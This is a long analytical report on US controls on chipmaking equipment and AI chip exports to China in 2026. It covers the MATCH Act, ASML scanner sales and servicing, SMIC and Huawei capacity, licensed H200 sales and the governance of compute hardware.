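The newest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers chips rather than chipmaking tools. It has been in force since 19 November and mostly concerns rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also gives foreign foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced logic chip is not a restricted AI chip. That could make it harder for Huawei to get dies from TSMC through shell companies, which would leave Huawei more dependent on SMIC.

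### How capacity grew under the controls

The 2022 rule applies to individual factories, so a company can own a restricted factory and an unrestricted one on the same site. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports lawmakers' concern that Chinese chipmakers buy equipment for older factories and later move it to more advanced ones. Officials have trouble ruling this out in advance because 28 nm lines and more advanced ones both need immersion scanners.

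The scanner rules left another gap. They classify machines by overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner places one pattern over another, because multipatterning depends on it. The American threshold is 2.4 nm. In 2023 the Dutch government set its own at 1.5 nm, which covered ASML's 2000i and later models but not the 1970i and 1980i, even though the 1980i can make 7 nm chips. BIS claimed authority over those two models only when they were bound for plants that made advanced logic chips. The Netherlands took over their licensing in September 2024, but SemiAnalysis reported that ASML could still ship 1980-series scanners to China a year later, including to some SMIC sites.

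Japan's controls took effect more than nine months after the American rule of October 2022, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after it. Chinese companies used such delays to stockpile tools. According to the trade group SEMI, sales of chipmaking equipment in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and nearly $50 billion in 2024. These figures include equipment for older chips, so they do not measure advanced capacity, but Chinese chipmakers could clearly still buy plenty of machines while the controls were tightening.

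ASML's sales followed the same pattern. China provided about 14% of its revenue in 2022 and 36% in 2024, according to its annual reports. The share fell to about 30% in 2025, as Manufacturing Dive reported, and ASML expects about 20% for 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The fall between 2024 and 2025 came mostly from growth elsewhere. ASML earned about €9.8 billion in China in 2025 (30% of €32.7 billion), only slightly less than the €10.2 billion it earned there the year before.

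Foreign companies also keep the installed machines working. Advanced lithography and etching tools need constant maintenance, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, swap parts and prevent breakdowns. American companies can't do this at advanced Chinese plants without a licence, but Dutch and Japanese companies have continued to. Chinese toolmakers can still buy parts from countries without matching rules, such as Switzerland.

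### The MATCH Act, clause by clause

Members of both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* in the House and Senate on 2 April 2026. The lead senators were the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Andy Kim, according to FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill. The bill addresses each of the gaps above (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

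It starts with "chokepoints". Within 60 days, officials would have to list every kind of chipmaking equipment that no "country of concern" produces in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. China is the main such country, alongside Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The test uses the situation on the day the bill becomes law, so a later Chinese breakthrough would not automatically free a tool from control. Some equipment goes on the list whatever officials find:

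- all immersion DUV scanners, "regardless of overlay", which would end the special treatment of the 1980i
- tools for etching and filling the vertical connections in HBM
- cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures and are important for flash memory
- machines that deposit cobalt, a metal used in some of the finest wiring

Within China, suppliers could send these tools only to existing factories that foreign companies own and operate, so Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants there would keep their supply.

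The next clause applies to buyers, namely five chip companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong) and any plant they own, have ever owned or direct. Naming the companies in law would remove BIS's discretion. Tom's Hardware notes that officials had to examine each affiliate separately under the Entity List, whereas the bill would automatically cover a subsidiary spun off next year. Huawei's partners in southern China would find it much harder to present themselves as independent.

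The clause also covers every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. Naura, AMEC and SMEE could no longer buy foreign parts that fall under the bill, and Aishengna would lose the critical components it reportedly still gets from Japan.

The text of the ban covers any plant belonging to one of the five companies, whatever the plant makes, although CNAS describes the ban as applying to "advanced fabrication facilities". Even if SMIC has capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month, the ban would affect about ten wafers of its older chips for every advanced wafer. These older chips are used in cars, appliances and power supplies.

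For all these plants, the bill requires a licence for servicing and directs officials to refuse applications. Its definition of servicing covers almost any help, in person or remote, including installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance practice.

The United States would first ask its allies to adopt the same controls. The table shows each deadline and the date it would fall on if the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026.

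| Days after signing | What the bill requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | List of covered equipment and plants | 1 March 2027 |
| 90 | Briefing to Congress on talks with allies | 31 March 2027 |
| 150 | Full controls on American equipment; certification that allies have matched them, or a list of those that haven't | 30 May 2027 |
| 180 | First annual report | 29 June 2027 |
| 240 | Latest deadline if officials use a one-time extension | 28 August 2027 |

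Officials could grant the 90-day extension only if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply, and they would have to explain how they were preventing China from stockpiling in the meantime.

If an ally still refused, Washington would apply its own controls to that country's exports. The bill covers anything that US export rules cover "or can be made" to cover. That includes any foreign machine that has American content or contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip. The bill also suggests the more practical method of restricting essential American components. ASML makes the light sources for its DUV scanners in San Diego, so Washington could pressure the company without Dutch help.

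An ally that adopted matching rules later could regain control of its own exports. The whole law would expire after five years.

### Its status in December 2026

In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks, reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, would include the MATCH Act and two bills on the sale and tracking of AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three.

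In early December the proposal seemed likely to stall. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The April text gives some support to his complaint, because one part of its definition of a covered plant extends to companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with a listed firm. That part also cites the wrong paragraph for the list of firms.

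IO+ published that story on the morning of 8 December. The same day, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill that House and Senate negotiators had agreed. All three chip bills were in it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which summarises reports by the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg. Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

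On 9 December the bill still needed votes in both chambers, and the House Rules Committee was due to consider it that day. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to argue against it, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The negotiators may have changed some of the April wording, including the clauses that Gallego thought too broad.

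### Would a sales ban cap China's advanced capacity?

Supporters argue that controls on machines stay effective longer than controls on chips. CNAS says that accelerators wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a country that can't make replacements will fall behind even if it smuggles in some chips. FDD Action calls DUV lithography the "most controllable choke point" in China's AI supply chain. McGuire, whose forecasts of Huawei's output appear earlier, also backs the bill.

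The record on EUV supports equipment controls. Only ASML makes the machines, the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China, and SMIC is still at the 7 nm level while TSMC makes 2 nm chips. The evidence for DUV controls is much weaker, since SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity reached an estimated 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 under three rounds of American controls. Supporters correctly reply that the DUV controls had many loopholes, but a ban in 2027 would come after China had already bought a great many scanners.

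ASML sells about 130 immersion scanners a year. If China's share of those sales matched its 20 to 30% share of ASML's revenue, it would get roughly 26 to 39 scanners a year. The real number is probably higher, because China buys no EUV machines and so spends a larger share of its budget on DUV. At the 5.6 scanners per 10,000 wafers estimated earlier, one year's imports could support 46,000 to 70,000 wafers of 7 nm-class capacity, but most of the scanners go to older lines and memory plants.

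SMIC's 45,000 wafers need about 25 scanners, and 100,000 wafers would need about 56. China could get the other 31 from a single year's imports or by moving machines out of older factories. It would also have time to buy more, because a supplier can deliver a high-priority order in four to five months, just within the bill's 150 days, and Chinese companies have known about the proposal since April. A sales ban alone would probably come too late to stop China from installing the scanners it needs for its 100,000-wafer target.

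The ban would hinder the reported 2030 target far more, because reaching it would take about 280 scanners. If Aishengna made 20 a year from 2027 to 2030, China would have 85 of its own. Those would meet less than a third of the need, even if they all performed as well as ASML's. Aishengna could expand faster, but it would have to do so without foreign parts.

The bill may affect AI accelerators sooner through memory. HBM is the tighter limit on Huawei's best chips, and CNAS notes that the bill would restrict CXMT for the first time. CXMT would lose access to Tokyo Electron's etching machines for HBM, but its stockpile of tools would help it through 2027. The ban would hurt CXMT more in 2028, when it hopes to make more than three times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026.

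### The objections from ASML and the Netherlands

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten said existing rules and agreements made the bill unnecessary. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to agree on restrictions through consultation.

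CNAS acknowledges that there would be diplomatic harm but considers it justified. It argues that no allied country wants to give up the Chinese market first, and that a deadline would solve this coordination problem. It also concedes that Washington has weakened its case by letting American companies sell some AI chips to China while asking allied firms to give up their revenue there. The bill's sponsors see American toolmakers as the ones treated unfairly. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Congressman Baumgartner, presents the bill as a way to make allies match limits that American toolmakers already face.

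The MATCH Act puts a large amount of ASML's sales at risk, but the company could bear the loss. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The research firm Morningstar, quoted by ABC News, estimates €5 billion to €7 billion and thinks ASML could redirect most of that demand to other customers. Boero's *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* (2026) reports that ASML warned on 9 December of cascading effects across the whole chip industry. This warning deserves attention because the servicing ban covers so many plants that make ordinary chips.

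ASML's main argument, though, is that the act would backfire. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that cutting off sales would make China develop competing machines faster. ASML has an interest in this conclusion. In an interview with the Dutch news agency ANP, carried as Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026), Dassen said he hoped American politicians would come to see the proposal as a bad idea after the midterm elections.

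The argument that export controls encourage China to develop its own lithography scanners has some merit. SMEE sold almost no scanners when Chinese chipmakers could buy freely from ASML. Within two years of the first Dutch restrictions, SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion scanner, and a year later Aishengna was delivering such scanners.

China set out to replace foreign equipment in 2015, before any of these controls, and Huawei began organising its own suppliers after the US added it to the Entity List in 2019. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to use domestic tools for at least half the equipment in new capacity. China's toolmakers therefore already have government money, a captive market and a strong motive. The MATCH Act would also push customers who still prefer ASML towards them, but the existing controls have probably caused most of the acceleration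 that Dassen warns about.

CNAS also replies that continued sales help China build its own machines, because Chinese engineers learn from the foreign ones and from the people who install and service them. The bill would stop both that training and the supply of parts to Chinese toolmakers. China's work on EUV suggests how slow development can be without them. China has had a strong incentive to build an EUV scanner since it lost access to ASML's, but it has only one prototype, which has yet to make a chip.

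The disagreement is therefore largely about which years matter. Low and colleagues expected Chinese scanners to be making 7 nm chips at commercial scale around 2035. If a total ban brought that forward to 2032, China would gain three years on its own scanners but lose 26 to 39 imported ones a year from 2027 to 2031, or 130 to 195 in total. That would favor the United States if the next five years decide who leads in AI, but China if the lead is still undecided in the late 2030s. The act would expire at the end of 2031, just before the Chinese scanners arrived in this example.

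### How soon a servicing ban would reduce output

Unlike a sales ban, the servicing ban could reduce existing capacity. Forecasts differ on how quickly this would happen. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the affected tools to be inoperable within a year, while FDD Action says the bill could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

The answer depends on how many scanners break down each year in ways that Chinese engineers can't repair, and on how many spares China has. The table uses three hypothetical loss rates. The second column assumes that SMIC keeps its 7 nm-class lines separate and starts with 45,000 wafers a month. The third assumes that China has 100 suitable immersion scanners, about three years of imports by the earlier estimate, and keeps 25 working on advanced chips by using the other 75 as spares.

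| Scanners lost each year | Advanced capacity after one year, with no replacements | Time until only 25 of 100 scanners work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36,000 wafers a month | About 6 years |
| 50% | 22,500 | 2 years |
| 90% | 4,500 | About 7 months |

The highest rate corresponds roughly to the experts' warning of failure within a year, but there is some evidence against it. American companies, whose machines do much of the etching, deposition and inspection in advanced Chinese plants, lost the right to service those plants in October 2022. SMIC still kept expanding its 7 nm-class production, so Chinese engineers evidently learned to maintain many of these tools or found other help. This is weaker evidence about scanners, which are more complex and which ASML's own staff have continued to service.

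China would also protect its advanced lines first. The government could order older factories to give them spare parts, engineers and whole scanners, so makers of ordinary chips might suffer before Huawei did. Moving scanners would work best before the ban, because a scanner needs careful calibration after every move and the bill would forbid ASML from helping.

Yields would probably fall before machines stopped working. A scanner that drifts by a couple of nanometres can still print a 28 nm chip, but it spoils layers that need several aligned exposures. A maintenance error at SMIC in early 2025 reduced yields even though foreign help was available. Any rise in defects reduces yields most for large accelerator dies, so AI chip output could fall early even though it has priority for parts.

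If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the servicing ban would apply to allied companies from about June to September 2027. Chinese factories have had months to stock up on spare parts, which might prevent a noticeable fall in yields for another three to six months. Wafers take around five months to become finished accelerators, so the ban would be unlikely to reduce the number of Ascend chips reaching customers before the first half of 2028. After that, China seems more likely to lose 20 to 50% of the scanners each year than to face a sudden halt, and the effect on AI chips would depend on how many machines it had moved from older lines by then.

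Chinese scanners could replace some of the losses. If the 20 machines that Aishengna plans for 2027 worked as well as ASML's, they would make up for even the 50% loss in the table. If they performed like the immature scanner assumed earlier, they would replace only about half of it. All of this assumes that ASML and Tokyo Electron withdraw their engineers. The Dutch and Japanese governments could adopt the controls but still grant licences freely, so the bill requires officials to certify every year that allied governments have a policy of refusing them.

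## How domestic supply bears on the sale of AI chips to China

China can import accelerators as well as make them, so the effect of an American export licence depends on how many chips Chinese factories can supply. While Huawei is short of chips, imports mostly add to China's computing power, but if it had chips to spare, each imported Nvidia accelerator might replace a Huawei sale. The United States relaxed its sales rules in January 2026, but few of the chips it approved had reached mainland China by December, largely because the Chinese government kept them out.

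### What Washington permits

The United States restricted sales of the strongest AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia later designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with fast memory but only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, which halted sales, and in July it assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences. John Moolenaar, chair of the House China committee, objected that the H20 had helped DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies to rise, Wccftech reported.

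The H200 is a much larger concession, because it matches the H100's peak arithmetic speed and has more memory. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would judge applications case by case. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the policy covers chips equivalent to or weaker than the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators are above that level. Trump had suggested in August 2025 that Nvidia might sell China a scaled-down Blackwell, but the policy would cover such a chip only if it was no stronger than the H200 and MI325X.

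As a condition of sale, the buyer must screen its own customers and an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Bringing the chips through the United States lets the government collect a 25% tariff when they arrive from TSMC in Taiwan. China may import no more than half the number sold in the United States, according to Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

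On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) published the first detailed licensing figures. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved over 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026. It lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon says have military links. McGuire called it "astonishing" that such companies accounted for over 30% of the chips shipped, but that figure is their share of approvals, and most of those chips had not been delivered.

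In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would require licences for AI chip exports to China (Roll Call, 2026). The act would also write some of the January conditions into law (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). By December the act was in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act.

The November 2026 rule restricts a different route, remote access to chips abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore legally use chips abroad that they could not buy. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units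 of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is only around 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster.

### What Beijing lets its companies buy

Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about the H20's security within weeks of its return in 2025 and discouraged companies from buying it. That November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

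Beijing has treated the H200 much the same way. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that "very few" had shipped. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August under individual Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Beijing was evidently willing to let them use Nvidia chips abroad, but the November rule now threatens that arrangement.

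| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Sellers' requests to Washington, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Washington's approvals in the same period | 879,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s received on the mainland by November 2026 | About 10,000 each for several large internet companies |

The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong comes from two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), and it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the 600,000 as sold, or the two people may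 be wrong about the number.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped these shipments. The halt does not necessarily affect the chips in Hong Kong, which US export rules already treat as part of China. If the stockpile is as large as reported and the licences stay valid, Beijing could let the chips into the mainland without any new shipment from Nvidia. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so 600,000 of them would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as all the accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

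### The arguments for and against selling

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until resigning in November 2026, argued for years that America should sell to China. The argument has three premises:

- China will soon supply itself, so refusing to sell gains little time.
- Refusal gives Huawei customers, whose money pays for better chips.
- Sales keep Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and leave Huawei's alternative short of users.

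If all three are true, a ban costs American companies revenue and strengthens their main Chinese rival. Huang said in April that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Opponents of the sales argue that imported chips add to China's total computing power. Chinese companies sell every accelerator they can make, so an imported H200 goes to a buyer who would otherwise have had to wait. Opponents also argue that the extra computing power would help China's armed forces. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

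The two sides partly disagree about different periods. Opponents are describing the present shortage, while much of Huang's case concerns who will dominate the Chinese market once it ends. The immediate dispute can be put as a formula:

displaced Chinese chips = domestic supply + imports − demand, or zero if demand is larger

Imported and domestic chips don't displace each other until their combined supply exceeds demand. This assumes the chips are interchangeable, which favors the displacement argument, because many of Huawei's chips have slower memory than the H200.

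### Evidence of shortage

Chinese accelerators became much more expensive during 2026. Besides the rise in the Ascend 950DT's price, the price of the slower 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan early in the year to over 80,000 in September, according to the Russian site CNews, citing Reuters. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20 to 30% in two months, and the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also raised their prices.

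Expensive memory explains part of the price increases, so they don't prove a shortage of accelerators on their own. But Nvidia was selling China $2.4 billion of chips around the same time, not far below Huawei's average of about $3 billion a quarter from AI processors. If those imports had been taking many customers from Chinese designers, the designers would have had trouble raising prices by as much as half.

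The price of the H200 inside China also suggests that AI chips are scarce there. A university bought two in October for 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026), which also reports a quote for an eight-chip server at triple the previous year's price. Huawei's 950DT costs 250,000 yuan and is about half as fast as an H200 in 8-bit arithmetic, so it costs slightly more for the same peak speed. Buyers would normally expect a discount for a chip with weaker software. One small purchase is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Huawei's own position that it can't meet demand at home.

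According to Ma, SMIC's Zhao said in November that the industry expected a severe capacity crunch in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. Zhao added that computing chips might stay scarce after the supply of memory chips recovered. A foundry benefits when customers fear shortages, but SMIC's factories are nearly full, which supports the forecast.

Goldman Sachs's figures indicate roughly how many imported chips China could absorb. They imply demand for about 151,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and domestic supply of about 15,000. If each SMIC wafer yields ten H100-equivalents, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would replace 5,000 wafers a month for a year, under 4% of the gap between demand and domestic supply. All 3.4 million chips that sellers asked to export would replace about 28,000 wafers a month, or a fifth of the gap. Goldman's demand figure includes phone chips,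 so the gap for AI alone is smaller, but even if AI accounted for only a third of demand, 28,000 wafers a month would not fill it.

Imports also bypass the American ban on selling HBM to China, since each H200 carries 141 GB of it. The chips in Hong Kong would hold 85 million GB. Epoch AI expects Huawei to build 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese memory in 2026, and if all of those were the smaller version, they would hold less than a third as much.

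### How well the premises hold up

The first premise, that China will soon supply itself, is wrong for the next two years. The second, that denying China chips helps Huawei by sending it more customers, is weaker than it sounds because Huawei already sells all the chips it can make. Denial can still raise Huawei's profits by letting it charge more. If Huawei sold all 750,000 of its planned 950PRs at the higher price, it would take in an extra 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion), minus the added cost of memory. That would help, but Chinese chipmakers can also draw on large state funds.

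The most persuasive premise in the case for sales is that they slow the improvement of Huawei's software by keeping Chinese developers on CUDA. DeepSeek's failure to train its R2 model on Ascend chips showed how much Huawei still has to fix, and developers fix software faster when they have no alternative. But keeping a large share of Chinese developers on CUDA would take a large number of Nvidia chips, and the larger the sales, the more they would add to China's computing power. Chinese developers have also stayed on CUDA without many legal sales at home. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. Closing those data centres to Chinese companies may therefore push more of them onto Huawei's software than refusing to sell them H200s did.

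Beijing has turned away computing power that its companies badly want, which complicates the arguments on both sides. If imports took nothing from Chinese chipmakers, it would have little reason to do this. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing prefers to build demand for its own industry. It may also fear that Washington could cut off supply again. Both motives concern future dependence rather than lost sales today, so they are compatible with the shortage. They also make Huang's strategy difficult to carry out, since Beijing can refuse chips that Washington has approved for sale.

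The evidence supports opponents of the sales on the immediate effect, because each H200 that reached China in 2026 probably added almost its full computing power to the country's total. The long-term effect on Huawei is less clear, but Chinese state guidance already gives Huawei many of the customers it would gain from a ban.

### If China reaches 100,000 wafers a month

Reaching the target would shrink the shortage but might not end it. If demand keeps growing at Goldman's rate, it will reach roughly 206,000 wafers a month in 2028, and an output of 100,000 would cover less than half of that. Most imported chips would still add to China's total supply rather than displace domestic chips. Bernstein expects Chinese capacity to make AI chips to exceed demand by then, in which case imports would displace far more domestic chips.

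Imported chips would first displace Chinese chips like Huawei's 950PR, which needs no HBM. An imported chip of similar ability would then compete directly with Huawei. H200s would displace few Chinese accelerators until Chinese HBM caught up.

Imports would also add proportionally less to China's supply. If a fifth of 100,000 wafers went to AI, and memory supply was not a constraint, Huawei could make about 2.4 million H100-equivalents a year. A million imported H200s would add about 40% to that, but would more than double Huawei's 2026 output. As China's output grew, each sale would do less harm to US security, and withholding it would give Washington less leverage. Huang's argument would then be stronger, but Beijing would have even less need to allow the imports.

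### Thresholds based on what China can make

A compromise would let American companies sell China any chip no better than those it makes itself, but it is hard to decide what counts as better. The table compares the makers' peak figures, and the Ascend 960DT's speed is an estimate based on Huawei's roadmap.

| Accelerator | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
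| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4 TB/s | Needs a licence |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 TB/s | Huawei's main product |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4 TB/s | Scarce for lack of HBM |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 1.3 | 6 TB/s | Case-by-case review |
| Ascend 960DT | About 1 | 9.6 TB/s | Due in early 2027 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | Over 2 | 8 TB/s | Above the January limit |

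If officials set the export limit at the level of Huawei's 950DT, the H20 could be sold to China but the H200 could not. Once Huawei launched the 960DT, the H200 could be sold too, and so could the B300 if the limit covered only bandwidth. But the 960DT reportedly depends mostly on Korean memory, so a limit based on Huawei's product list would count smuggled or stockpiled parts as Chinese capability. A chip that Huawei made in tiny numbers could also lead officials to allow the sale of hundreds of thousands of American chips.

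Officials could avoid this by counting only chips made from Chinese dies and memory, and only once they were in volume production. They would also need to limit the quantity sold. The January rule caps it at a share of American sales, regardless of Chinese supply. A quota equal to China's output would have allowed roughly 500,000 H200s in 2026, if accelerators that rely on foreign memory were not counted. But it would double China's supply, and it would grow as SMIC did. A quota makes more sense for limiting sales under a policy that already allows them than for keeping China behind.

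### Chips from foreign foundries

Chinese designers have also obtained computing power by having foreign foundries make their chips. The largest known case involves Sophgo, which placed orders with TSMC. In October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although Huawei had been barred from using TSMC since 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei. The United States added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

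About 2.9 million Ascend dies came from TSMC this way. At the yields assumed earlier, SMIC would have needed about 207,000 wafers to make as many, which is over ten months of its entire advanced output at 20,000 wafers a month. The 910-series accelerators that Epoch AI attributes to Huawei from late 2024 through 2026 need about 3 million dies, including those lost in packaging. TSMC's dies could account for nearly all of these. SMIC also made some Ascend dies, so part of the TSMC stockpile may remain unused.

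BIS responded in January 2025 with its foundry due-diligence rule. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip at 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip, and apply for a licence, unless it can show otherwise. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes three ways to do that. Washington could have approved the designer, the foundry could verify the chip itself, or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

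At the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, 30 billion transistors fit on about 217 mm² of silicon, a quarter of the largest possible die. Several such dies would make a capable accelerator, and officials feared that Chinese-owned companies in Southeast Asia would split designs to stay under the 30-billion-transistor limit. The November 2026 rule leaves only the approved-designer route for companies based in or owned from China, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

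The change immediately affected several Chinese AI chip designers that, according to Caixin, were still using Samsung's and TSMC's supply chains. Samsung has told some Chinese customers that it will pause deliveries of certain processors while it seeks licences. Those designers will have to wait for capacity at SMIC. Caixin expects the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers but help Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers. In the short run, the benefit will come mostly from higher prices, because SMIC can't quickly make more wafers.

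### Chinese accelerators abroad

The November rule also gives Huawei a chance to sell chips in other countries. Exporting American accelerators to the five countries just named now requires a licence, unless the user has its headquarters in the United States. The bank Jefferies expects the new rules to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in 2027, according to Technopolis News. Some of the affected customers may look for another supplier.

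Huawei has very little to offer foreign buyers yet. Its forecast revenue from AI processors for 2026, $12 billion, is about a quarter of Jefferies' lower figure, and it is already limiting supplies abroad. China's total chip exports are growing fast and reached $341 billion in the first ten months of 2026, but they are a poor guide to how many accelerators it sells abroad, because Huawei's AI processors would make up under 4% of that total even if it had exported every one.

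Foreign buyers also face legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could breach American export rules, since Huawei had probably designed or made them with restricted technology. A government can accept that risk more easily than a cloud company that also wants to buy from Nvidia.

Beijing may still export a few thousand accelerators for diplomatic reasons, even during a shortage at home, but large commercial exports would require much more output. At 100,000 wafers a month, a tenth of the 4.8 million Ascend 950s in the earlier one-fifth scenario would be 480,000 chips a year. Huawei could offer the 950PR first, which would suit customers who want to run existing models cheaply. Buyers who want to train large models would probably have to wait until Chinese HBM is plentiful, and Chinese AI companies will compete with them for the same chips.

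## What growing Chinese supply means for compute governance

Compute governance includes more than export controls. Governments can also track chips and check what their owners do with them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that four properties make hardware easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models:

- It is detectable, because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power.
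- It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a physical chip.
- It is quantifiable, because people can measure and report computing power.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, because a few companies dominate several essential steps.

The supply chain they described runs through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. They warned that this concentration could change over time, and that governing hardware gives affected countries a reason to build their own supply chain.

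### A second supply chain and the four properties

A large data centre's cooling equipment and power supply make it about equally easy to find whoever made its chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that satellite images reliably reveal facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. One automated classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. At about 1 megawatt, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. It takes two Huawei Ascend 950s to match one H100, so a Chinese data centre that uses them probably has to be somewhat larger for the same computing power, which makes it a little easier to spot.

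AI chips are harder to trace in China. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It could attribute another 1.12 million to China but not to specific companies. Researchers can compare Nvidia's accounts with those of its largest customers, but Huawei publishes no comparable figures for its accelerators.

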